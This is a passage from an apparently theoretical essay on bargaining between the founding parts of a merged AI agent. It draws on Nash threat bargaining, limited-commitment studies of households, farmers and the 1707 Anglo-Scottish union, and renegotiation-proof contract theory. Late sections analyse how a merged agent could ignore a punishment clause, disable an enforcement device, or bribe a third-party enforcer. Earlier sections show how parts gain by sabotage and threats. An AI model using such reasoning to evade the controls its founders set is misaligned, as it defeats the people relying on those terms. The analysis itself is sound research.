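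The parts might also try to change the payoffs from a deadlock. Suppose some routine work continues during a deadlock and gives each part 0.3, so the Nash solution is an even split. B's part then finds a way to disrupt all the work that benefits A, though this would lower its own payoff by 0.1. The baseline becomes (0, 0.2) and B's share rises to 58%, and B's part never has to carry out the threat as long as it works.

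For small changes to the baselines, sabotage benefits the saboteur if the other side's loss, multiplied by that side's weight, exceeds the saboteur's own loss, multiplied by its own weight. The weights are those that would produce the current deal. At an even split they are equal, so B gains from any disruption that hurts A more than it hurts B. At a 76/24 split in A's favor, A's weight is 0.64 and B's is 0.36, so sabotage could help B even if it hurt B up to 1.8 times as much as it hurt A. The side with the smaller share therefore has more to gain from sabotaging the baselines.

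If a deadlock leaves both parts with 0 and nothing worse is possible, neither can threaten the other. A part can still prepare for a deadlock by securing something for itself. If B's part could keep enough machinery running during a deadlock to get 0.3 while A's part got nothing, B's part would receive 62%.

Nash analysed a contest like this in 1953. In his model, two parties each commit to what they will do if talks fail, then bargain from the payoffs that these threats would produce. Each party wants the threat that most improves its own terms, even if carrying it out would hurt that party too. The model works only if the threats are binding, because a part that could change its mind would usually abandon such a harmful threat once the talks had failed.

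### Fallbacks that depend less on threats

Recording the founding point would remove the incentive for sabotage after the merger, since nothing the parts did later could alter it. But it would increase the founders' incentive to improve or exaggerate their outside options beforehand, and the record could become less relevant as circumstances changed.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor looks for a baseline that can change with circumstances but doesn't reward threats. Diffractor starts from a rule under which each side's fallback is the action that maximises its own payoff minus the other side's, and the two sides then split the surplus evenly. Under this rule, someone who discovers a free way to do $1,000 of damage to another person can demand $500 not to use it.

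Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options never makes a party worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If someone installs a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve instead. A driver following a good rule might yield to an opponent who can't turn but not to one who refuses to.

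Diffractor proposes using a correlated equilibrium as the fallback. This is a joint plan, possibly based on a shared random signal, that no party would want to depart from given the instruction it receives. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees red expects others to be crossing, so stopping is in the driver's own interest. If negotiations fail, each side's part of the plan is therefore its best response to the other's. In the sabotage example, B's part would not disrupt A's work in such an equilibrium, because it would lose 0.1 by doing so and gain nothing once talks had failed. The baseline would stay at (0.3, 0.3), and the parts would split the resources evenly.

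Sabotage that didn't lower B's own payoff could still be part of an equilibrium, since B would be indifferent to it. There are usually many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. A commenter on the post adds that an agent might change its preferences before bargaining so that harmful actions become its real best response. The commenter also suggests basing the fallback on what happens when negotiations actually fail. Agents that always reach agreement would never observe this, so the suggestion may work only if negotiations sometimes fail.

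Another possible fallback comes from Ngo's work on coalitional agency. The parts could vote on what to value, with one ballot drawn at random deciding the result. If they don't reach a compromise, each part gets its favourite outcome with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If A's part had 74% of the votes, the disagreement payoffs would be 0.74 for A's part and 0.26 for B's, and the Nash solution would give A 76%. The growth to 4 units doubles the radius of the frontier, which would double both disagreement payoffs and leave A's share unchanged. The voting shares would then replace the lost outside option. But Ngo notes that voters who can bargain have a reason to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions. B's part could vote for an outcome that harms A, then offer to withdraw that vote in return for a concession.

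With three or more parts, some may also threaten to act together. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends the Nash solution to such cases. The extended solution subtracts each individual's disagreement payoff as usual, but uses what a group could get on its own only to limit which deals are possible. Suppose three parts divide one unit, value it in proportion to the amount they get, and have nothing to fall back on individually. If two of them could seize control and keep 60% between them, the solution is still a third each, because the pair already gets 67%. If they could keep 80%, they get 40% each and the other part gets 20%.

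A pair would therefore gain from improving its ability to seize control only if it could then keep more than 67%. The solution also still subtracts individual disagreement payoffs, so each part would have a reason to improve its own position in a deadlock or damage another's.

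## What happens to human bargains when exit becomes easier, harder or impossible?

The choice of baseline would matter less if people rarely reopened their bargains when their alternatives changed. Spouses, farmers who insure each other and nations that unite make long-term deals that nobody can fully enforce. Economists have studied what happens to some of these deals when leaving gets easier or harder.

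### Weights that move only to prevent a departure

In models of limited commitment, the parties follow an agreed plan until one of them would do better by leaving. That party's weight in joint decisions then rises just enough to keep it in the relationship. If no deal is good enough for both, they separate. Limited commitment lies between full commitment, where the weights never change, and no commitment, where the parties bargain afresh in every period from their current alternatives.

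Suppose A and B agree on the 76/24 division but can still leave. Each payoff is an average over the rest of the relationship, and the deal gives A a payoff of 0.873. If A's outside option rises from 0.6 to 0.8, A still prefers to stay, so the division doesn't change. If it rises to 0.9, A will stay only if its share rises to 0.9², or 81%. That lowers B's payoff from 0.488 to 0.436, but B accepts because it has no better outside option.

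The table shows A's share under each kind of commitment. The last column gives the Nash solution with the current outside options as the disagreement point.

| What happens to the outside options | Full commitment | Limited commitment | No commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 76% | 76% | 87% |
| A's rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 76% | 81% | 94% |
| A's disappears | 76% | 76% | 50% |
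| A's rises to 0.9, then disappears | 76% | 81% | 50% |
| A's disappears and B's rises from 0 to 0.6 | 76% | 64% | 24% |

Under limited commitment, the parties adjust the plan only to stop someone from leaving, so losing an outside option changes nothing. The weights stay where the last adjustment left them. If A's option rises to 0.9 and later disappears, A keeps the 81% it gained in the meantime.

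Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues point out in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* (2023) that this still takes a lot of commitment. With an outside option of 0.8, A would get 87% in a fresh bargain but doesn't ask for one. Something must stop A from asking, and something must stop B from cutting A's share once A can no longer leave.

### Insurance between farmers

Fear of losing the other side's future cooperation can be enough to sustain a bargain. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) models two farming households with uncertain harvests, no way to store food and no court to enforce promises. Each agrees to help the other in bad years. A household with a good harvest is tempted to keep it all, but it would then lose the other's help for good and might also face a penalty such as public shame. It will therefore share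 only as much as it expects to gain later by keeping the agreement.

For each combination of harvests, there is a range of weights at which neither household would leave. In an efficient arrangement, the households keep last year's weights if these lie within this year's range, and otherwise move them to the nearest end. They move the weights as little as possible because steady weights mean full insurance, where what each household eats depends only on the total harvest.

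Suppose the households' preferences make each one's weight equal to its share of the food. The made-up ranges below are for household 1's share, which starts at 45%.

| Harvests | Ranges that overlap | Ranges that don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household 1 does better | 50–70% | 55–70% |
| Both do equally well | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Household 2 does better | 30–50% | 30–45% |

With the overlapping ranges, household 1's share rises to 50% the first time that household has the better harvest, then stays there forever because 50% lies in every range. With the non-overlapping ranges, the share rises to 55%, stays there until household 2 has the better harvest, then falls to 45%, and keeps alternating between the two forever.

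Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, proved that if the parties can sustain at least one full-insurance deal, every efficient arrangement eventually settles on one. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, showed that if the parties are too impatient to sustain such a deal, efficient insurance always remains incomplete. Making exit harder has a similar effect to making the parties more patient. In Ligon and colleagues' model, households can sustain any full-insurance deal if the penalties for breaking a promise are large enough.

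The threat to withdraw all help has the same weakness as permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma, since both households would want to cancel the punishment. Ligon and colleagues therefore replace it with the efficient arrangement that is worst for the cheater. The other household would refuse to renegotiate this arrangement because it is the best one for them, so the deal passes Farrell and Maskin's weak test for renegotiation-proofness.

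Ligon and colleagues tested the model on data from three Indian villages. They used households' actual incomes to predict how much each household would consume under full insurance, limited commitment, and limited commitment without memory. Without memory, the weights return to their starting values whenever possible. A household then can't get more help now in exchange for a smaller share later, so the households insure each other less well. Limited commitment with memory came closest to actual consumption in all three villages. It explained how consumption responded to changes in income, but wealthier households consumed less than it predicted.

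### The threat of an uncooperative home

Many models of marriage use divorce as the disagreement point. *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market* (Lundberg and Pollak, 1993) instead uses an uncooperative marriage, in which the spouses stay together but fall back on traditional gender roles. This is an inside option, so spouses can go on bargaining even if divorce is impossible.

Suppose A and B can't divorce, and living together without cooperating would be worth 0.3 to A and nothing to B. If they bargain with that as the disagreement point, A gets 62%. Now suppose the 0.3 comes from a child benefit, and the government starts paying it to B instead. B then gets 62% and A gets 38%, even though they still can't divorce. If the disagreement point were divorce instead, the change would matter only if it affected what each would have after a divorce. Lundberg and Pollak conclude that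 paying mothers instead of fathers can change how existing couples divide their resources, though it need not.

In a limited-commitment model, the fallback can also be an uncooperative marriage instead of divorce. A would then keep the 76% as long as B could get no more than 0.488 by refusing to cooperate. Making divorce impossible would therefore protect A only if B would be badly enough off without cooperation.

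The possibility of later bargaining can also make couples turn down good opportunities. Lundberg and Pollak (2003), in *Efficiency in Marriage*, examine two-earner couples deciding where to live. Suppose spouses A and B split 1 unit of resources evenly and could have 1.2 units by moving to another city. The move would damage A's career, and later bargaining would cut A's share to 24%, or 0.29 units. A will refuse to move, even though a binding promise to split resources evenly would give each spouse 0.6. Lundberg and Pollak note that spouses can seldom make such promises, and that choices about education, children and paid work raise the same problem.

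### Do the weights in a household move?

Economists can't observe a couple's weights directly, so they look for changes in behaviour that a change in weights would cause. If a couple is fully committed, news that improves one spouse's bargaining position shouldn't affect how they divide their resources. Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, tested this with data from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey and strongly rejected full commitment.

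That result shows that the weights move, which can happen under either limited commitment or no commitment. To tell the two apart, Theloudis and colleagues looked at the effects of past news. With no commitment, only current circumstances matter, whereas with limited commitment an earlier gain in bargaining power should persist, as A's 81% did.

Theloudis and colleagues used a US survey that followed married couples from 1999 to 2019, and measured unexpected changes in each spouse's wages. A spouse with more bargaining weight should get more leisure. If a past wage rise increased a spouse's weight, that spouse should work less now and the partner should work more, after accounting for the couple's income and wealth. The researchers mostly found this pattern, and rejected both full commitment and no commitment.

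However, Theloudis and colleagues found that spouses' past bargaining weights had only a weak effect on their current ones. In one version of the model, a 1% change in a spouse's previous weight changed the current weight by only about 0.015%. Most of the change should carry over if weights stay fixed until somebody is about to leave. Couples also differed greatly, and many behaved as if fully committed. The sample included only couples who stayed together for at least three rounds of the survey, with both spouses in paid work, so it left out many of the marriages in which bargaining had failed.

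The newest study, *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues, 2026), extends the test to 39,804 households in 15 European countries. It also checks whether each effect has the sign that limited commitment predicts, which makes it possible to reject the theory. For example, if a wage rise made a woman work more in later years, it would not have increased her bargaining power as the theory requires.

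Chiappori and colleagues rejected both full commitment and no commitment in 11 countries, though in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Spain at least one of the two rejections was significant only at the 10% level. They could reject neither in Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the UK. They found evidence against limited commitment only in Greece, and it was marginal (p = 0.087). In most countries, a 10% change in past wages altered a spouse's current hours by up to 1% through its effect on the weights.

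These studies leave two gaps that matter for a merged agent. A higher wage improves a spouse's prospects after divorce, but it can also make an uncooperative marriage more bearable, so the results don't show whether the couple bargains under the threat of divorce or of an uncooperative marriage. The main equations also assume that a fall in wages has the equal and opposite effect of a rise, so they don't test the prediction that would protect A, that a party can lose its outside option and still keep its full share.

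A household's weights can shift without any renegotiation, since a difference in patience can move them under the original plan. *Consume now or later?* reports that allowing for limited differences in patience within households was enough to explain the choices of 98.4% of the sample.

### When one spouse can leave without the other's consent

Changes in divorce law are a more direct test of how exit affects bargains. Until the late 1960s, most Americans could divorce only if both spouses agreed or one proved a fault such as adultery. Between 1970 and 1990, the number of states that let one spouse end a marriage alone rose from 3 to 35. In some states, each spouse kept whatever was in their own name after a divorce, while community property states equally divided what the couple had acquired.

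In *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, Voena (2015) used these differences to study couples who had married before the laws changed, which separates the effect on existing bargains from the effect on who marries whom. The table gives the effects of introducing unilateral divorce reported in Voena's 2013 draft, with assets in 1990 dollars.

| How the state divided property | Change in the couple's assets | Change in wives' employment |
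| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally | Up $12,159 | Down 5.8 percentage points |
| By whose name was on the title | No significant change | No significant change |

Voena explains the difference with a limited-commitment model. Before the reforms, a wife in a community property state was entitled to half the couple's property if they divorced, but she couldn't use this as a threat because her husband could refuse to divorce. Once she could divorce without his consent, some wives had an outside option better than their current deal, and their husbands had to offer more to keep them. Time-use surveys suggest that wives in these states used the change to get more leisure, with little increase in housework.

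Voena estimates that before the reforms, a wife's weight in the couple's decisions was about a third of her husband's. This low weight explains why equal division favoured wives. A wife who had an equal say but earned less than her husband might have needed more than half of the savings to keep her standard of living after a divorce, so equal division could have left her worse off.

Other explanations could account for part of the results. A wife who expects half the property has less need to keep a job as insurance against divorce, even if nothing changes within the marriage. The rise in savings could reflect couples preparing for a greater risk of divorce. The fall in employment was immediate but faded, whereas limited commitment implies that a gain in bargaining weight should last. Voena's model assumes limited commitment under unilateral divorce, so its fit doesn't rule out couples bargaining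 afresh every year.

Couples who still needed each other's consent to divorce come closest to bargaining without an exit. Some of their states began to let courts divide property fairly instead of by legal title. This changed what each spouse could expect after a divorce, but Voena found no clear effect on the savings of couples who remained under mutual consent. The terms of an exit seem to matter much less when neither party can leave without the other's consent. These couples may still have bargained, though, since each spouse could threaten to stop cooperating at home.

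Easier exit also makes a marriage less useful as a long-term contract. Lafortune and Low argue in *Collateralized Marriage* (2023) that a jointly owned house can replace some of the lost security. The law divides joint property at divorce, so the house gives the lower-earning spouse some protection.

### A union that abolished its founders

The union of 1707, in which the parliaments of England and Scotland agreed to replace themselves with a single Parliament of Great Britain, is a closer match for merged founders. Both had tried to strengthen their positions beforehand with threats. The Scottish parliament threatened to choose a different monarch from England's, and the English parliament threatened to block major Scottish exports unless the Scots moved towards a settlement.

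Under the treaty, Scotland received 45 of the 558 seats in the new House of Commons, access to English trade, and about £398,000, mainly to compensate it for taking on a share of England's debt. The founders meant some terms to be permanent. Scotland's highest civil court was to remain "in all time coming", and the new Parliament could change Scottish private law only for the "evident utility" of people in Scotland.

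But the treaty created no separate body to enforce these terms, and the two parliaments that had agreed to them no longer existed. In 1712 the new Parliament restored the right of patrons, who were often landowners, to choose ministers in the Scottish church. Many Scots considered this a breach of the guarantees given to the church in 1707. A year later, during a dispute over extending a malt tax to Scotland, the Earl of Findlater, who had helped negotiate the union, asked the House of Lords for permission to introduce a bill dissolving it. The motion failed by four votes.

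In *MacCormick v Lord Advocate* (1953), Scotland's Court of Session considered whether the treaty could be enforced. John MacCormick, a campaigner for Scottish self-government, argued that the new queen's title of Elizabeth the Second breached the treaty, because neither Scotland nor Great Britain had had an Elizabeth the First. The court dismissed the case because the treaty had no rule on numbering monarchs, MacCormick had no standing to sue, and the judges knew of no authority for testing a government act of this kind against the treaty.

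The senior judge, Lord Cooper, nevertheless doubted that Parliament could change whatever it liked. He called unlimited parliamentary sovereignty an English principle with no counterpart in Scottish constitutional law, and saw no reason why the new Parliament should have inherited only English characteristics. But he thought there was little point in asking what Parliament could lawfully do without asking who could stop it. He left open whether a court could protect the terms on private law and on the court itself.

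Later judges have left most of this unresolved. In *Gibson v Lord Advocate* (1975), a fisherman argued that opening Scottish waters to boats from other European countries broke the promise about private law. Lord Keith held that fishing rights of this kind were a matter of public law, and that courts shouldn't decide whether a change was useful to the Scots. He too left open what would happen if Parliament tried to abolish the Court of Session or the Church of Scotland. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that a later Act of Parliament could override the guarantee of equal treatment in trade in the similar union of 1800 with Ireland.

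The states that founded the union can't reopen it either. In a 2013 legal opinion for the British government, the international lawyers James Crawford and Alan Boyle concluded that the union had extinguished Scotland as a state, whether it created a new state or enlarged England. An independent Scotland would most likely be a new state, while the rest of the UK would continue as the existing one, so independence would not bring back the two parties to the treaty.

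People in Scotland regained a possible exit. They got a parliament in 1999, and in 2014 they voted on independence in a referendum that the British government had allowed. Shortly before the vote, with the polls close, the leaders of the three main British parties promised the Scottish Parliament more powers. Voters rejected independence by 55% to 45%, and a 2016 Act gave the parliament new powers over tax and welfare. This resembles limited commitment, where a party gets better terms when it might leave, though the leaders' promise may not have decided the result. Exit still depended on London's consent. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament couldn't hold another referendum on its own authority.

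### What spouses and nations keep

A spouse who can't divorce still has preferences, skills and a capacity to earn that could become useful if the law changed. Scotland kept its courts and church after the 1707 union with England, and nearly three centuries later it still had millions of people who could vote for a new parliament. An agent that has handed over everything in a merger keeps none of this, and if the merged agent has no parts, nobody is left to want an exit or create one.

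In the limited-commitment model, A's share is safe when its outside option disappears, but only because A can still punish B for breaking the deal. A farmer with no alternatives, for example, can still refuse to help a neighbour who cheats. After a merger, A has no help to withhold, so the model no longer implies that A's share is safe.

If the merged agent has parts, they are more like spouses who can't divorce than farmers who can leave. They could still refuse to cooperate, and they might eventually be able to leave again if they kept control of machinery or knowledge that the others needed. But spouses bring their own abilities to an uncooperative marriage, while the founding bargain can determine what each part can do in a deadlock.

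## Do contracts designed to survive renegotiation carry over to a merged agent?

Founders who worry about later bargaining could try to write a founding bargain that nobody will want to reopen. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s. In their models, two parties sign a contract that a court will enforce against either of them, but they can replace it whenever both agree. The contract therefore can't protect them from changes they will both want later.

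The contract also sets the disagreement point for any renegotiation, because a court enforces the existing terms if either side rejects a proposed change. A's 76% would be safe if a court enforced it, because 76/24 lies on the Pareto frontier and A would refuse any change that gave B more. The terms that are hard to protect are those that served a purpose when the parties signed them but later become inefficient.

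### Writing the new terms in at the start

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) studies a seller and a buyer who sign a long-term contract but can't commit not to renegotiate it. Only the buyer knows how much the good is worth to them. The seller would like to set a high price and promise never to lower it. But a buyer who refuses that price reveals that they probably value the good less, and both sides then prefer a cheaper sale to no sale. Buyers who expect this will wait for the lower price. Hart and Tirole found that the best long-term contract is closely related to the outcome when the seller can't commit to future prices at all.

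If the parties can foresee how they will renegotiate a contract, they can write the result into it at the start. This is the renegotiation-proofness principle, which *Ex post renegotiation-proof mechanism design* (Neeman and Pavlov, 2013) credits to Mathias Dewatripont. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1988) gives a short proof for an employer who makes all the offers. Suppose the employer offers contract 1, expecting to replace it later with contract 2. The employer could offer contract 2 at the start, and it would last. Replacing it would require a contract 3 that was better for the employer and at least as good for the worker, but if one existed, the employer would have planned to replace contract 1 with contract 3 instead of contract 2.

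Suppose a merged agent's founding bargain divides 1 unit of resources 76/24 between its parts, A and B, and leaves any later resources idle until the parts agree how to use them. If 3 more units arrive, the parts will bargain from their existing payoffs, and A will end up with 59% of the total. Founders who foresee this can give A 59% of the 4 units in the original bargain. Each part then gets what it would have got by renegotiating, so there is nothing left to renegotiate.

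The principle lets the founders limit their search to contracts that will last, but the best of these may be much worse than a contract they could use if they could bind themselves not to renegotiate. It also assumes that they know exactly how any outcome would be renegotiated. Neeman and Pavlov study designers who don't know this and need a contract that will survive every plausible way of renegotiating. In some settings no such contract exists.

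Farrell and Maskin's weak renegotiation-proofness is a different idea. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) point out in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that players in repeated games may later want to renegotiate the punishments. The parties to a contract may want to renegotiate even if everyone has kept to it, because they have learned or done something since they signed. A contract also needs someone to enforce it, whereas players in a repeated game enforce their agreements themselves.

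### Once the effort is spent

Fudenberg and Tirole's main result concerns a worker whose effort the employer can't observe. The employer doesn't mind risk, but the worker does. To motivate the worker, the employer has to make pay depend on results, which also depend on luck.

Suppose a project succeeds 80% of the time if the worker tries hard and 40% of the time otherwise. The worker's utility is the square root of their pay, minus 2 if they try hard, and they could get a utility of 4 elsewhere. The cheapest contract that gets the worker to take the job and try hard pays 49 for success and 4 for failure.

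| | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Worker's utility if they try hard | Worker's utility if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original contract | 49 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed pay, offered once the work is done | 36 | 36 | 4 | 6 |

Under the original contract, the worker does equally well whether or not they try hard, and economists usually assume that such a worker tries hard. The employer then expects to pay 0.8 × 49 + 0.2 × 4 = 40. Once the work is done but before the results are in, the risk can no longer motivate the worker. The worker would accept a fixed 36 instead, which saves the employer an expected 4. But a worker who expects to receive 36 whatever happens won't try hard.

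The employer therefore can't get hard work for certain. In equilibrium, the worker tries hard only some of the time, and can choose between risky pay and a fixed 16. The employer would still like to insure a worker who tried hard, but can't tell whether this one did. Making the risky option safer would attract a worker who hadn't tried, unless the employer also raised the fixed pay. In this example, raising the fixed pay costs at least as much as the safer option saves when the chance of hard work is at most two thirds. If the employer paid enough to give the worker 1 more unit of utility in every case, that limit would rise to 71%.

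The result depends on who makes the new offer. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, notes that in later models with one round of renegotiation, the original outcome survives if the worker makes the offer, because an employer has reason to suspect a worker who asks for insurance.

Fudenberg and Tirole's result depends on the worker and the employer having separate interests, and on only the worker knowing how hard they tried. A merged agent without parts has no need to pay itself to try. If it has parts that do separate work, the problem can return. A's part might run a factory and receive a larger share when output is high, which exposes it to risk. Once the work was done, all the parts would want to remove that risk. If the parts could inspect each other's records, they could reward effort directly, and no part would have to bear the risk.

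### Punishments that both sides would cancel

*Implementation and Renegotiation* (Maskin and Moore, 1999) starts from facts that both parties know but a court can't verify. Suppose a seller can spend 6 to improve an item, which raises its value to a buyer from 10 to 20, but the court can't tell whether the seller has made the improvement.

Without a contract, the buyer and seller would split the item's value, so the price would be 10 with the improvement and 5 without it. The seller would have to spend 6 to gain 5, so it wouldn't make the improvement. A contract that sets the price just below 20 but lets the buyer refuse delivery doesn't help, because the buyer will refuse even an improved item and then bargain the price down to 10.

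The buyer and seller could instead each report to the court whether the item is improved. The buyer pays 19 if both say yes and 9 if both say no. If they disagree, the court destroys the item. If this threat were credible, neither would gain by lying, and the seller would earn 10 more by making the improvement. But after a disagreement, both would rather trade than see the item destroyed, so they would cancel the punishment and split the value. A buyer who owed 19 could therefore lie and pay 10.

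Maskin and Moore prove that no contract between these two can solve the problem if neither minds risk. The amount the buyer pays after a disagreement must be high enough to stop the buyer from denying a real improvement, and low enough to stop the seller from claiming a false one. After renegotiation, this amount is at most 5 higher for an improved item than for an unimproved one, so the contract can't reward the improvement with more than 5. In general, the seller can recover no more than half the benefit.

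A contract can get around the limit if the punishment is over before anyone can cancel it. If both parties dislike risk, the contract can punish them with a random payment from one to the other. Both would prefer to avoid the gamble, but if a machine draws the amount at once, they have no time to call it off, and afterwards the winner won't give the money back. Maskin and Moore disagree with each other about whether this is practical. Robert Evans (2012) shows that a small cost of sending a message can serve the same purpose, because the sender can't recover it. With such costs, renegotiation hardly restricts which efficient outcomes a contract can achieve.

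Maskin and Moore's limit would apply to parts that knew something the rest of the merged agent couldn't check, such as how much a new machine helps B's goals. A merged agent without parts has no conflicting reports to reconcile. But it may still have to decide whether to carry out a wasteful punishment, and will have the same reason to cancel it.

### Choosing the default and who has the power

Maskin and Moore take the parties' bargaining strengths as given, but Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, let the contract set them. Their contract gives one side all the bargaining power and fixes what happens if renegotiation breaks down. They show that this can make the outcome fully efficient.

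In the example above, suppose the contract gives the seller all the bargaining power and the default is no trade. The seller can then charge the full value of the item, which is 20 with the improvement and 10 without it. The improvement now earns the seller 10 more and costs 6, so the seller makes it.

If both sides need to invest, each in its own performance, the default has to give the side without bargaining power a reason to do so. That side gets only what the default guarantees, such as a certain quantity at a certain price, so the contract can set a quantity that makes the investment worthwhile. The side with bargaining power gets everything above the default, so it bears the full consequences of its choices.

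Aghion and colleagues show that ordinary contract terms can both set the outcome if renegotiation fails and shift bargaining power. Under a specific-performance clause, a court orders the parties to carry out the promised trade if they don't agree on new terms. A penalty for delay weakens the bargaining position of the side that pays it, because that side loses money by waiting. One party could also deposit money that it gets back without interest once the parties settle, so it loses more interest the longer the talks last.

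Maskin and Moore object that this covers renegotiation under the contract but not what happens if the parties abandon it. The method works only if someone enforces the default and the penalties while the parties bargain.

Founders could build such an enforcer into a merged agent with parts, and might even leave the bargaining to programs that renegotiate by fixed rules. The split would depend heavily on bargaining power. In the example with 3 new units, A gets 59% of the total under the Nash solution. A would get 94% if its part could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and 19% if B's part made the offer instead. A merged agent without parts has no separate parties to hold this power.

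### Before and after the handover

Contract theory applies directly to promises that A and B must keep before they merge, such as maintaining their equipment or leaving their goals unchanged. At that stage they are still separate, they may have private information, and a court might be able to enforce a contract between the companies that own them.

The merger can even make one of these promises more secure. Suppose A builds machinery for the merged agent, and it will be several years before anyone knows how good the machinery is. To give A a reason to take care, the founding bargain assigns A's goals a higher weight if the machinery works well and a lower one if it fails. Once A has finished building, both founders would gain by replacing this gamble with a fixed weight, just as the worker and the employer both gain from fixed pay. If A expects this, it will take less care.

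The founders' promise holds if they merge as soon as the machinery is finished, because they have no time to renegotiate before the merger and neither is left to cancel the gamble after it. A merged agent built to follow the bargain would adjust its weights when it saw how the machinery performed, much as Critch's robot does when it sees the colour of the cake.

After the handover, A and B can no longer agree to waive the terms that govern the merged agent, and they also can't ask a court to enforce them. Unless someone else can compel the merged agent to comply, a term will bind it only if its goals or construction make it comply.

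### A clause that requires waste

Suppose the founders add a clause to the bargain that requires the merged agent to destroy half its resources if it ever departs from the 76/24 division. They hope the threat will make it keep to the division.

With the agreed weights of 0.64 and 0.36, the agent has no reason to depart, so the clause makes no difference. It could matter if a fault reset the weights to equal values. The agent would then value its options as follows.

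| What the merged agent does | Value with equal weights |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps the 76/24 division | 0.680 |
| Switches to an even split and destroys half the resources | 0.500 |
| Switches to an even split and destroys nothing | 0.707 |

If the agent expected to carry out the clause, it would keep the 76/24 division, because 0.680 is more than 0.5. But once it had switched to an even split, it would get 0.5 by carrying out the clause and 0.707 by ignoring it. An agent that values only outcomes would therefore destroy nothing. It can foresee this before it switches, so the clause doesn't deter it.

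The buyer and the seller cancel their punishment for the same reason, but they have to agree on a new deal first. Private information or a dispute over terms can prevent this agreement, so an inefficient contract sometimes stays in force. A merged agent without parts doesn't need anyone's consent to cancel a punishment.

Replacing the waste with a transfer doesn't help either. Suppose the clause requires the agent to give A 90% after any departure. With equal weights, the agent values a 90/10 division at 0.632, so it would still choose the even split. But if the merged agent has parts, A's part would gain from this clause and could refuse to waive it. The clause would then work like penance in the prisoner's dilemma.

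The wasteful clause would bind an agent without parts only if the agent valued something besides the resulting division. For example, its utility function might subtract a penalty for ignoring the clause that is larger than 0.207, the difference between 0.707 and 0.5. But founders who could add this penalty could also make the agent value the 76/24 division directly, and a fault that changed the weights might change the penalty too.

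An updateless agent, like Garrabrant's couple, might also carry out the clause, but an agent that still followed the founders' policy would keep to 76/24 anyway.

The remaining possibility is to take the decision away from the agent. A separate device could detect a departure and immediately destroy half the resources, like the machine that draws the random payment in Maskin and Moore's solution. The agent would then face a choice between 0.680 and 0.5, as long as it couldn't disable the device.

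Such a device could also go off by mistake and destroy half the resources, which would lower the value of the outcome by 0.215 under the agreed weights. A reset to an even split would lower it by only 0.027, so even a device that prevented every reset would be worth having only if a reset was about eight times as likely as a false alarm. B would also have little reason to agree to the device, since B would gain from a reset.

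### A third party that outlives the founders

The founders could have the merged agent forfeit resources to a third party instead of destroying them. A fine wastes nothing, and the third party has a reason to object if others try to cancel it. Neeman and Pavlov show that when three or more parties all know the facts, a contract can achieve any efficient outcome by having two of them report the facts and pay large penalties to the others if their reports differ. With only two parties, the contract can't penalise both at once, because they would agree to cancel the penalties.

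Maskin and Moore use a third party to solve the seller's problem. The seller announces whether the item is improved. If the seller says no, the price is 10. If the seller says yes, the buyer can accept a price of 20 or challenge the claim. A challenge cancels the trade, and the buyer pays the third party a fine of 12.5. The buyer and seller can then renegotiate and split the item's value. The table shows the buyer's payoff after the seller says yes.

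| | Buyer accepts | Buyer challenges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The item is improved | 0 | −2.5 |
| The item is not improved | −10 | −7.5 |

The buyer challenges only false claims. A seller who lies gets 5 after the challenge instead of 10, so the seller tells the truth. The improvement now earns the seller 10, and the third party doesn't need to know anything about the item.

This arrangement is weak because the third party can make a secret deal with the buyer. Suppose it promises to refund 7.5 of the fine if the buyer challenges an honest seller. The buyer pays a net fine of 5, then buys the improved item for 10, and ends up with 5 instead of 0. The third party keeps 5, and both gains come at the seller's expense.

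Whether a contract can prevent such deals depends on what the colluders can enforce. In *Contracting with Third Parties*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) assume that the people involved see the messages and payments made under the original contract, but the enforcer of a side deal does not. A builder might plan to trigger a fine on an architect and share it with the third party. But the third party could keep all the money and deny there was a fine, and the side deal's enforcer couldn't check. They show that a well-designed contract can therefore work even with a corruptible third party.

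Bull (2009), in *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side Contracting in Team Production*, reaches the opposite result for a team that wants to discourage shirking. In Bull's model, a side deal can depend on the same messages as the original contract. A worker and the third party can then act as one player, so adding the third party doesn't change what the team can achieve. Bull thinks most real side deals could depend on the same messages.

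A third party that polices a merged agent is even easier to corrupt, because the agent can bribe it directly. Suppose an outsider, C, will receive half of all the resources if the agent departs from 76/24. With equal weights, the agent would give up as much as 7% of the resources to be free to split the rest evenly. C gets nothing if the agent keeps to the deal, so it would gain by accepting 5% to waive its claim. Paying C a regular fee to enforce the deal wouldn't solve this, because the agent could offer slightly more than the fee for C not to enforce it.

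The deal might survive if C didn't know the agent's weights. C might then suspect that the agent would depart from 76/24 even without a waiver. If C thought the chance of this was above 10%, its claim to half the resources would be worth more than a 5% bribe.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) found in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* that ignorance can protect a contract in this way. In one of their examples, a player would gain 1 by accepting a stingy offer and 3 by accepting a generous one. The player signs a contract with an outsider under which accepting any offer costs 1 more than refusing. Accepting a stingy offer is then no better than refusing, so the player can credibly threaten to refuse.

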